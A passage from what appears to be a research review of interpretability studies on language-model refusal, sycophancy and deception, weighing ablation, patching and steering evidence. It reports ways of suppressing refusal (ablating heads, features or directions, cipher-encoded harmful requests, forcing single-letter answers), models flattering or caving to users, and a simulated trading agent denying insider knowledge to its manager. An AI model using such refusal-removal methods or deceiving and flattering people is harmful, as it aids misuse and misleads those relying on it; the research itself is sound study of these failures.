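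The leading head therefore barely changed what Phi-4-mini wrote, while some larger groups changed it a great deal. The group of 10 had a larger effect than the group of 26. This may be chance, or the larger group may include heads that reduce refusal, which Frank also found. In Gemma-2-2B, a wide intervention only reduced refusals from 30 to 29 of 30, although that model's leading head had the highest necessity of the three models.

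Frank also checked whether an activation measure could predict the replies. Across 96 replies, the change in the projection on a "sensitive subject" direction correlated with refusal at 0.43. Within each condition, the correlation was −0.09. The measure partly distinguished interventions that stopped refusals from those that did not, but it showed no sign of predicting which prompts would change. The within-condition figure is uncertain because three of the five interventions produced almost no variation in the replies.

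### Why an intervention can leave refusal unchanged

If removing a head changes an internal score but not the replies, other components may have compensated for its loss, or the head may contribute to refusal but too little to change whether the model refuses. The explanation may also be wrong, or the sample may be too small to detect a modest effect.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found evidence of backup in sparse autoencoder features. They looked for features whose ablation made a model answer harmful requests, and used a judge model to check the full replies. Ablating the 110 features they found in Llama 3.1 8B worked on about 70 per cent of 861 harmful prompts, and ablating the 2,538 they found in Gemma 2 2B worked on about 33 per cent.

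Many of these features (77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma) were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. When Prakash and colleagues left the inactive features out of the ablation, the number of prompts on which it worked fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though ablating an inactive feature should do nothing. This is probably because the inactive features switch on once the others are ablated.

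It is less clear that these features are a backup for detecting harm. In Llama, 74 per cent of them became active on system tokens after the ablation, almost all of them on the marker that opens every text. The model processes text from left to right, so nothing in the request can affect its activations at that marker. The features may be reacting to the ablation itself. They could still support refusal more generally, since strengthening such features at the opening marker made Gemma refuse harmless questions. Ablating random active features had almost no effect, but this control does not show whether ablating random inactive ones would have an effect.

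Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, offer a more direct test for backup. They measure a component's effect twice, before and after removing the main components:

growth = size of B's effect with A removed − size of B's effect with A intact

Neither a dormant backup nor an irrelevant component has any effect in the intact model, so no score measured on that model can distinguish them. The backup can be identified by removing the component it backs up, because only the backup then gains an effect.

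Gong and colleagues tried this on the Mary and John sentences. Removing the three main name mover heads changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Ranking heads by growth recovered the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

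They also removed the main heads while holding the backups at their original activations, and the logit difference dropped sharply. The same approach could separate the explanations for a null result on refusal. In this table, A is the head under study and B is a suspected backup:

| Test | If B is a backup | If A's effect is too small | If A is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A and hold B at its original activation | Refusals fall | Refusal log-odds fall, but replies stay the same | No more change than with a random head |
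| Remove A and B | Refusals fall far more than the separate effects suggest | Changes in log-odds roughly add up | Same result as removing B alone |
| Remove A on prompts the model only just refuses | Little change if B compensates fully | Some refusals disappear | No change |

The test should freeze only the suspected backups. If L13.H7 is a trigger that works through later heads, freezing all of those heads would block its effect and make it look irrelevant.

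Frank did not run this test, but another experiment makes backup the most plausible explanation for Phi-4-mini. When harmful requests were written in a simple cipher, an automatic check found no refusals in 120 replies. It found 58 after Frank copied in L13.H7's activation from the plain version of each request. One head could therefore restore about half the refusals, although removing it from ordinary runs stopped almost none. We would expect this pattern if either of two components is enough to cause a refusal. However, nobody checked those 58 labels by hand, and the same experiment in Qwen restored no refusals, perhaps because there were so few to restore.

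L13.H7 may also have only a small effect. If a model's refusal log-odds are 5, it refuses 99.3 per cent of the time. Lowering the log-odds by 3.4 per cent, which is roughly L13.H7's necessity, reduces that to 99.2 per cent. Ten effects of that size combined would still leave it at about 96 per cent, so they could not explain a fall to 8 refusals in 33. Some of the ten heads must have much larger effects, or the heads must compensate for one another.

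Varying the strength of an intervention helps detect effects below the threshold. Frank did this with the "sensitive subject" direction in Qwen, using eight prompts about Tiananmen Square that the model always refused. Refusals fell gradually to zero as the intervention grew stronger, so someone who tried only a weak intervention could have concluded that the direction did not matter. Null results may also be more common in larger models. The largest effect of weakening a direction in a single head was 1.42 nats per token in Phi-4-mini and 0.08 in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4.

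Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backups are dormant at all. They argue that many apparent backups push against the main component all the time, and that removing the main component merely releases this opposition. On their account, a component's contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here λ is the strength of the main component's signal, from 0 (no signal) to 1 (the intact model). The slope γ is negative for a component that opposes the main component, called a counterweight. If a counterweight contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is gone, it should contribute 0 at half strength. A dormant backup would do nothing until the signal became weak enough to switch it on.

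Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models with true and false statements, using logit difference as the score. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted fairly well what the components contributed at strengths in between. Nobody has shown the same for refusal, but the distinction between counterweights and dormant backups matters there. Counterweights are active during ordinary refusals and belong in an explanation of them, whereas dormant backups explain only what happens after damage. Gong and colleagues' measure could miss a counterweight, because a change from −1 to +1 reverses the effect without making it larger, so researchers should record the sign of the effect as well as its size.

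### Harmfulness and refusal

Even a direction that reliably changes the replies may not represent refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting after the request. Activations clustered by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and by whether the model refused at the second. A harmful request that the model accepted therefore clustered with harmful requests at the end of the request, but with accepted requests at the end of the prompt.

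Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rate cannot distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the expected answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

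In the comments on a LessWrong post about the paper, a reader pointed out that "refusal rate" meant two things. It was the share of replies with a standard refusal phrase in the ordinary test, but the share of "No" answers in the harm question test, and answering "No" is not declining to answer. The research team accepted in reply that the refusal direction may work in a "more shallow" way, by producing refusal tokens.

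This also weakens part of the result. If the refusal direction promotes negative words, it would produce "No" however the model judged the request, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same. The change to "Certainly" is more convincing because a direction that only promoted refusal words should not cause it.

A prompt's projection on the harmfulness direction is not, by itself, a reliable measure of whether a model considers the request harmful. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured the direction in 75 trained models, and in 71 of them the last token of the request explained the projections. If harmful and harmless prompts tend to end differently, a direction taken from that position may partly reflect the ending, although Zhao and colleagues' steering results show that their direction does more than that.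 Other researchers have still built on the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. *HARC* (2026), for example, trains models to couple the two directions so that jailbreaks are less effective.

The distinction also affects methods that select a direction by internal similarity. COSMIC, the method developed by Siu and colleagues, compares average activations in the 10 per cent of layers where harmful and harmless prompts differ most. It gives each candidate direction the score:

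score = cos(harmless + direction, harmful) + cos(harmful − direction, harmless)

The plus sign means adding the direction and the minus sign means removing it. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a perfect score is 2. The best candidate makes the model's internal representations of harmless prompts resemble those of harmful prompts, and vice versa.

COSMIC's score doesn't require a list of refusal openers. It works even on models manipulated into refusing everything, where the first token can't be used to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But a direction that does nothing can still score high. If harmful and harmless activations already have a similarity of 0.9, leaving them alone scores 1.8 out of 2. The score is therefore useful for ranking candidate directions but not for judging whether the best one works. A direction can also score well by reproducing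 any difference between the two sets of prompts, including harmfulness. Siu and colleagues tested their chosen directions on generated replies, where they did about as well as directions selected by first-token scores. This is good evidence that COSMIC finds useful directions, but it doesn't show what those directions represent.

### A circuit that refuses more than its model

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched base models, which have had no safety training but still refuse some harmful requests, for a small set of MLP neurons that would produce refusals on its own. It scored these candidate circuits by their outputs. The search rewarded a circuit for giving a high probability to refusals, rewarded the rest of the model for giving a high probability to harmful answers, and penalised large circuits.

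| Model | Full model refuses | Circuit alone refuses | Rest of the model refuses | Share of neurons in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 100% | 0% | 0.74% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35% | 100% | 0% | 0.80% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 100% | 0% | 0.75% |

These circuits are both sufficient and necessary when judged by refusal rate on requests from a dataset that was not used in the search. Removing the circuit also made the models answer far more harmful requests, while removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. But the circuits are not faithful. The Mistral-7B circuit refuses 100 per cent of the requests, while the full model accepts 84 per cent of them, and the circuit does not explain why. A circuit that answered every prompt with "I can't" would also refuse 100 per cent, so a circuit's refusal rate on harmless requests matters as much as its rate on harmful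 ones.

Independent searches in the same model found circuits that shared only 26 per cent of the neurons appearing in either. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model implements refusal redundantly. Perhaps it does, but if one circuit backed up another, some refusals should survive when either is removed. In the base models, no refusals survived removal of the circuit. The circuits may share a few essential neurons, or the search may be flexible enough to build a refusing circuit from many different sets of neurons.

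The search considered only MLP neurons, whereas Frank concentrated on attention heads. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, compared MLP and attention weights by copying each from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They read every reply themselves. In a model based on DeepSeek-R1, copying the MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three sets of 30 harmful prompts, and copying the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. Copying the MLP weights also produced more refusals than copying the attention weights in a pair of Llama models.

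This does not refute Frank, because copying weights shows where safety training stored the changes that produce refusal, while swapping activations shows which components carry information about a particular prompt. A head could pass on a signal that MLP blocks created. Zong and colleagues also found that copying more of the safety-trained MLP layers sometimes reduced refusals, as one might expect if some components counteract others. The MLP weights that restored refusal in the DeepSeek model also made it refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts, which a score based only on harmful requests would not have shown.

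### When adding and removing a direction disagree

A direction that controls refusal should cause it when added and stop it when removed. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, used this test to estimate how many directions refusal needs. They tried sets of 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions, and counted a reply as a success only if it changed in the intended way and was still coherent. If refusal needs three directions, the success rate should rise until three are used and then level off, whether the directions are added or removed.

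In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests. This direction need not be unique, since different ways of calculating it gave similar control. When an instruction told the models to refuse everything, removing as many as five directions did not reliably stop the refusals in Llama. In Qwen, removing directions changed some replies but made many incoherent. Removing the direction for harmful requests also did little to stop instructed refusals, although the two kinds of refusal can be worded almost identically.

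Wang, Miehling and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a more complex geometry, but their method allows a simpler explanation. They took activations for harmful requests from the prompts, but took those for general refusal from the last token of a finished response, when the model had already refused. The general-refusal directions may therefore represent having written a refusal more than deciding to write one, in which case removing even more of them might not help.

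Mistaken refusals of harmless requests seem to differ from justified ones too. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied tasks such as translating or classifying a sentence with alarming content. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the usual refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent, but reduced mistaken refusals by less. In layer 17, the average direction for mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the usual one, and the direction for mistaken refusals varied from task to task. Removing the usual direction to fix mistaken refusals would therefore weaken justified refusals more.

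## Sycophancy and errors in harmful contexts: where restored accuracy can be used

Unlike refusal, which has no single right token, some other safety behaviours can be tested using questions with known answers. A researcher picks a factual question that the model answers correctly, then adds something that makes the model answer wrongly, such as a user's mistaken opinion or a hint that the user is planning harm. Restored accuracy has a clear meaning here: the share of lost correct answers that an intervention brings back. Logit difference does too, because the question provides the two answers to compare.

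Restored accuracy can be used only if the model can answer the question correctly, because otherwise agreeing with the user doesn't replace a correct answer. The question format must also preserve the behaviour, which is harder to arrange.

### What the multiple-choice format removes

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from the WMDP benchmark, each once with four answer options and once without any. Llama-3.1-8B refused many of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Its multiple-choice answers were about as accurate on questions it usually refused in open form as on questions it never refused.

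The instruction to reply with only a letter, more than the options themselves, led Llama to answer questions it usually refused. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice, the probability of starting with "I", its usual refusal opener, was about 50 per cent when the prompt listed the options without this instruction. It fell to about 5 per cent when Epifantsev and colleagues added the instruction.

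They argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they removed the ten attention heads that most directly promoted the answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 77 to about 65 per cent, and the probability of "I" rose from under 1 to about 5 per cent. This is weak evidence that the heads suppress refusal, because lowering the letters' logits raises the probability of every other token. Removing random heads had little effect, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because it didn't lower the letters' logits. In Qwen3-8B, the probability of "I" stayed near zero after the ablation.

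A multiple-choice test is therefore a poor way to find out whether a model would refuse. It can still show which answer a model picks when it has to choose one for someone it should not help.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied errors in harmful contexts in Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported preliminary results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They wrote 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement of harmful intent. The model answered all the questions correctly without the statement and 48.1 per cent correctly with it.

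They first checked whether the model still represented the right answer internally. A feature that normally marks correct answers was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93 per cent of cases, so the model had mostly retained this information.

The problem arose in the model's attention heads. Each head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and takes most of its information from the positions that match best. On ordinary questions, certain heads attended to the right option and copied its letter forward. Under harm pressure, they attended about equally to both options, and often slightly more to the wrong one. Goel and colleagues traced this to a "refuse-and-redirect" feature, which in ordinary conversations is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. When this feature is present in the query, the heads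 attend less to text that other features mark as harmful.

They tested the explanation by trying to restore the original accuracy:

| Intervention | Accuracy | Share of lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 0% |
| Steer against "refuse-and-redirect" | 93% | 87% |
| Do so only in the queries of some middle-layer heads | about 93% | about 87% |
| Lower "harm detection" on the right option | no consistent recovery | not reported |
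| Raise "harm detection" on the wrong option | 81% | 63% |

Steering against "refuse-and-redirect" gives the best evidence, because it restored about 58 of the 67 lost answers without using the answer key. Raising harm detection on the wrong option requires the key, and it drives attention away from that option, leaving only the correct one of the two. Part of the 81 per cent therefore reflects information the researchers supplied, although the result supports the idea that these heads avoid text marked as harmful.

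The failed intervention counts against the simplest version of the explanation. If harm detection on the correct option drives the heads away from that option, lowering harm detection should bring them back. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm across many layers and several features, so lowering one feature would not be enough. They also found that "refuse-and-redirect" interacts with parts of the activations that their features don't capture.

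An accuracy of 48.1 per cent on two-option questions is hard to interpret. A model that always withheld the right answer would score zero, while one that guessed would score about 50 per cent. The figure could mean that Claude deliberately avoided the right answer on half the questions or that it was close to guessing on all of them. Asking each question many times would help distinguish these possibilities.

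*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses repeated sampling to label similar answers as lies. In one example, a model chose B in 12 of 15 samples without the harmful framing and A in 4 of 5 samples with it. The paper labels an answer a lie if it departs from the model's usual answer, even if the usual answer is wrong. This is a better criterion for withholding than accuracy, because a model can be honestly mistaken. Not every model withholds in this way. Qwen3.6-27B often wrote in its reasoning that it should refuse, then answered truthfully anyway.

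An intervention that restores accuracy in harmful contexts makes the model more useful to someone who has just announced a harmful plan, so the higher accuracy does not improve safety.

### Opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads

For sycophancy, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, separated the components that register a user's opinion from those that retrieve an answer. They used four-option science questions and compared three runs:

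| Run | What changes | Model's answer in their example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | (D), helium, which is correct |
| Deceptive | The user says "I believe the answer is (B)" | (B), hydrogen |
| Label-swapped | Helium now has the label (B), and the user gives no opinion | (B), helium |

The model changes its letter from D to B in both altered runs, but only the deceptive run contains an opinion. Chen and colleagues copied activations from the plain run into each altered run and measured how far this restored the original letter, using the logit of the plain run's letter minus the logit of the altered run's letter (LD). They normalised LD like the faithfulness ratio for circuits, so that 0 means no change from the altered run and 1 means full recovery of the plain run's value.

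Suppose LD is 4 in the plain run and −2 in the deceptive run. A patch that raises LD from −2 to 1 scores 0.5, and the model gives the right answer again. If the patch raises LD only to −0.5, it scores 0.25 and the model still agrees with the user.

In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the last token's activation had almost no effect on the label-swapped run up to layer 16, but a large one from layer 17. In the deceptive run, the effect began around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer. Some heads before layer 17 mattered only in the deceptive run, and Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads. Later heads mattered in both runs, so they probably retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give.

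Patching from a run with the right answer can restore that answer simply by copying it across. The label-swapped run controls for this. The opinion heads didn't restore the old letter in that run, so copying is unlikely to explain their effect.

Chen and colleagues also measured the letters that the models chose. They first patched groups of opinion heads from the plain run, then tried setting single heads to zero:

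| Model | Sycophancy rate after patching | Largest accuracy gain with an opinion, one head ablated | Largest accuracy loss without an opinion, one head ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

The sycophancy rate was 100 per cent before patching because Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which a wrong opinion had changed a correct answer. In Llama, at least one of three wrong opinions changed the answer on 32.8 per cent of the questions that the model reliably answered correctly without them. Chen and colleagues then used whichever opinion had the strongest effect. The results therefore explain cases where a wrong opinion changed the model's answer, but not why its answer didn't change on the other two thirds of the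 questions.

Patching is a cleaner test of whether a head carries the opinion, because ablation sets the head to zero and so also removes anything else it does. Ablation is more relevant to reducing sycophancy in practice, when there is no opinion-free run to copy from.

Most of the top opinion heads also matter under some other phrasings. Eight of the top ten were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element", and when the user proposed the wrong answer in a second turn. But only four of the ten were the same when the user just objected and asked "Are you sure?". Other heads became important in that case, and several encoded the original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. An explanation based on a single "sycophancy circuit" would miss this difference, even within multiple-choice questions.

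### Late layers and shifts in attention

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) places the effect of an opinion later in the same Llama model. The study used the logit lens, which passes each layer's activations through the output layer to see which answer is most likely at that point. The user's answer became the most likely around layer 19. The logit lens detects information only once it resembles an output token, so it would miss the earlier signal that Chen and colleagues found by patching. The two results are compatible, but someone who relied on the logit lens alone would look for the cause of sycophancy too late in the model.

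Wang, Li and colleagues also used patching. Copying plain activations into runs with an opinion lowered Llama's sycophancy by 36 per cent, and the reverse swap raised it to 47 per cent. However, they patched at layer 32, the model's last layer, where the activation at the final position largely determines the next token. Swapping it therefore mostly swaps the answers, so the results give little evidence of where the opinion took effect.

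Their behavioural measures are more useful. They classify each answer as correct, as agreeing with the user, or as an independent error that matches neither the correct answer nor the user's. An intervention that merely disrupts the model should produce more independent errors, which the sycophancy rate alone would not show. The seven models tested agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7 per cent of the time on average, and claims of expertise made little difference.

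Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, show that attention patterns can be misleading. They told Gemma-2-9B to play three sycophantic personas, who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and compared its attention heads with those under a neutral persona. Head L26H12 had the largest shift in attention for all three, yet removing it barely changed the output. L30H7 didn't stand out on any of six measures of attention and output size, but removing it had an unusually specific effect on sycophantic runs.

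"Output" here means the next-token distribution, which Jain and colleagues compared by KL divergence. They did not score full replies after ablating the heads. Ten of the most important heads together accounted for less than 5 per cent of the effect of removing a whole layer, so L30H7 may also matter little for what the model writes.

### General improvement and bias against the user

An intervention can raise accuracy under pressure without reducing sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, let them answer freely, and then had the user object and ask whether they were sure. A judge model marked both answers. Telling Gemma to stay truthful raised the accuracy of its second answers from 42.6 to 48.1 per cent, but the share of correct first answers that it abandoned stayed at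 40.7 per cent.

The control is to measure accuracy before the user objects and to count reversals only among answers that were correct at first. Genadi and colleagues report both, so we can calculate where the correct second answers came from when they steered attention heads against a sycophancy direction:

| Correct second answers, as a share of all questions | Gemma, unsteered | Gemma, steered | Llama, unsteered | Llama, steered |
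|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer was also correct | 31.1% | 35.9% | 25.0% | 38.4% |
| First answer was wrong | 11.5% | 17.7% | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Total | 42.6% | 53.6% | 37.2% | 49.3% |

Second-answer accuracy rose by 11 or 12 points in both models. In Llama, all the gain came from keeping correct answers. In Gemma, more than half came from correcting answers that had been wrong before the user said anything. Those corrections are welcome, but they aren't resistance to sycophancy.

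Steering along a random direction is another necessary control. In Llama, steering the heads along the sycophancy direction lowered the reversal rate from 51.7 to 25.0 per cent, but a random direction also lowered it, to 42.7 per cent. About a third of the improvement could therefore come from disturbing these heads in any way. In Gemma, the random direction made reversals slightly more common.

Because of Chen and colleagues' screening, their models begin with perfect accuracy on the plain questions. A drop in accuracy would therefore reveal damage, but a general improvement would go undetected. Adding questions that the model sometimes gets wrong would fix this.

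A bias towards contradicting the user can also look like restored accuracy. If the user is always wrong, a model that rejects everything the user says will never be sycophantic. *SWAY* (2026) notes that a model that always gave the same answer would score close to zero on the paper's measure of sycophancy.

The control for this is to test models with a user who is right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and added a hesitant suggestion of the correct answer. Models trained with its method accepted the correction 65 to 80 per cent of the time. Simply asking Llama 2 to reason step by step led to a slightly higher acceptance rate than the trained method (75.2 against 72.1 per cent), but was poor at reducing sycophancy. Neither a high acceptance rate nor a low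 sycophancy rate is conclusive on its own, so a study needs both.

The low rate at which Anthropic's Opus 5 adopts users' suggestions may reflect stubbornness as much as independence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Sonnet 5. But when a source described as reliable made the suggestion and a change was warranted, Opus changed its answer only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet. Methods for reducing sycophancy within a single model also tended to lower both rates.

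Directions can have the same fault. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites earlier evidence that steering against a sycophancy direction also reduces agreement with users who are right. It finds a similar effect on models' ability to correct themselves, and the size of that effect depends on the maximum reply length. A test that allows only a one-letter answer gives the model no chance to reconsider, so its results may not predict what the same intervention would do in a conversation.

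### From a letter to a conversation

Agreeing with a wrong answer is only one kind of sycophancy. A model can also flatter the user, soften its criticism or omit it, and none of these requires a false statement. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, a doctor praises a patient who has private doubts about her treatment. When Gemma played the patient, the neutral persona asked about the treatment, but all three sycophantic personas thanked the doctor and didn't mention the doubts, an omission that checking against an answer key would not identify as an error.

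One of these kinds of sycophancy can even increase while another decreases. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models at several stages of training. One benchmark measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer after the user disputed it. Another, ELEPHANT, used open-ended advice to measure whether a model validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise.

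| Model | Abandons a correct answer, base model → after instruction training | ELEPHANT score, base model → after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% → 53.4% | 41.2% → 76.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% → 60.5% | 52.9% → 83.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% → 50.9% | 47.5% → 74.5% |

By the end of instruction training, all three models were less sycophantic than their base versions by the factual measure and much more sycophantic by the social one. In SmolLM3, the factual improvement came from an intermediate training stage, which cut its factual sycophancy rate to 24.5 per cent before instruction training raised it to 53.4 per cent. The exact differences are uncertain because the base models produced some malformed replies, which Yang and colleagues filtered out. Still, the opposite changes in all three models would be hard to explain if both benchmarks measured one underlying tendency.

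Yang and colleagues also tested whether a mechanism found using answer letters carries over to free text. They calculated a sycophancy direction from the activations on "A" and "B" answers and chose the layer where steering most changed the preference between the two letters. They then steered the models on 20 open-ended prompts about plausible but misguided beliefs, and a judge scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100.

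| Model | Unsteered score | Change with direction added (standard error) | Change with direction subtracted (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 23.0 | +26.5 (6.7) | −6.2 (4.2) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 27.2 | +0.8 (3.4) | −11.0 (3.2) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.5 | +20.2 (6.7) | −5.2 (3.3) |

The direction carried over from multiple choice to free text, but unevenly. Adding it made SmolLM3 and Tülu clearly more sycophantic but hardly affected OLMo. Subtracting it had a clear effect only in OLMo, though with 20 prompts, the smaller changes in the other two models could be due to chance. The weak effect of adding the direction in OLMo seems partly due to the choice of layer. Yang and colleagues had excluded layers where steering moved too much probability away from both answer letters. That rule was sensible for multiple choice, but one of the excluded layers produced a larger increase in sycophancy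 in free text.

Chen and colleagues' test without answer letters is less informative about conversation. They used trivia questions with free-form answers and found that eight of the top ten opinion heads were the same, which shows that the heads don't merely track letters. But Chen and colleagues still scored the patches by the logits of the first token of the right and wrong answers, and they acknowledge that extended dialogue remains untested.

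Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate directions for sycophantic agreement and for genuine agreement, where the user is right. When they steered Qwen3-30B along the sycophancy direction in multi-turn conversations, the model gave in earlier, and the effect was 13 times as large as that of the genuine-agreement direction. This is good evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separable in free text. However, they calculated the directions from labelled replies in the same conversation benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show that a direction found with short questions would work in longer conversations.

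They also tested a sycophancy direction on factual questions, where steering barely changed how often the model correctly agreed with true claims. This control could have detected only a small drop, because the model did so in just 6.2 per cent of its replies before steering.

Accuracy scores can miss sycophancy even when the model writes freely, as an example from Genadi and colleagues shows. Asked whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans, the unsteered Gemma abandoned its correct answer when the user objected. The steered model kept the correct answer, but it still began "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies." The judge, instructed to grade only factual accuracy, counted this reply as a success despite the flattery.

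A judge can score flattery too, but a single sycophancy score may hide what changed. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a judge correctly identified which of five personas had produced a reply 57.8 per cent of the time, although a probe could separate the three sycophantic personas perfectly using activations. Of six scored traits, only flattery clearly distinguished these three personas, and all three scored at or near the maximum for failing to correct the other person. The perfect separation may partly reflect the wording of the persona instructions. Probes still reached 96.7 per cent when the situation alone created pressure to be sycophantic, but those situations also differed in wording.

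Evidence from one kind of sycophancy should count only for that kind until someone has tested the same intervention on the others. This includes the evidence for the heads that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found using feedback on poems.

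## Deception: what outputs and token preferences can show

With an answer key, researchers can tell that a statement is false, but not why the model made it. For example, a language model might play Alpha, an automated trading system, in a simulation. A colleague tells Alpha about a merger that is not yet public, Alpha buys the shares, and its manager, Amy, asks whether it knew about the merger beforehand. The model answers "No". It may have lost track of the tip among the other messages, or it may be continuing a story about a crooked trader. The software may have picked "No" at random even though "Yes" had the higher score. Or the model may have answered "No" to make Amy believe something false. The text is the same in all four cases, so a behavioural criterion applied to this one reply can't distinguish them.

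### Two definitions of deception

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. The system need not literally have beliefs or goals. For managing risk, they argue, it is enough that the same behaviour would count as deceptive in a person. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title, also sets intentions aside, but adds that the person misled must act in a way that benefits the system.

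Even under this definition, a count of false statements is not enough to show deception, because somebody has to end up believing them. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that a claim about misleading people normally needs a test with people, and that a judge model's judgment is not enough.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use a stricter definition because they want to detect models that scheme against their developers. They count behaviour as deceptive only if the system does it because of the effect on someone else's mind. A stick insect doesn't meet this definition, because it misleads birds but can't do otherwise. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may not meet it either, since it may have learned only that whining opens doors. A poker player's bluff does meet it, because the player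 bluffs to affect what the opponent thinks and would play differently against an opponent who could see the cards.

To show intent, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a general test of intention. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

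Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, which they had instructed to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped once the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. The equivalent for Alpha would be to guarantee that Amy will think the trade was legitimate, whatever Alpha answers. If Alpha denied the tip only to create that belief, it would no longer have a reason to deny it.

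The test can mislead when the added sentence changes more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence, which named the explosive, may have changed how GPT-4 interpreted the request or weighed helpfulness against harm.

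The best definition of deception depends on the claim being made. Park and colleagues count sycophancy as deception, while Smith and colleagues exclude it because developers can measure and correct it from behaviour alone. Someone deciding whether to release a chatbot can reasonably use the definition by effect, but explaining the mechanism requires the stricter one. If ablating a component makes a model say fewer false things, the component may have been causing mistakes or encouraging role-play, which the definition by effect does not distinguish from an aim to mislead.

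### Role-play and changed beliefs

Researchers often produce deception by giving a model a role. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether some documents are still secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were, and included stage directions such as "My voice is steady and firm". MASK would score this reply as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was an attempt to fool anyone, since an actor who speaks a false line is not lying to the audience.

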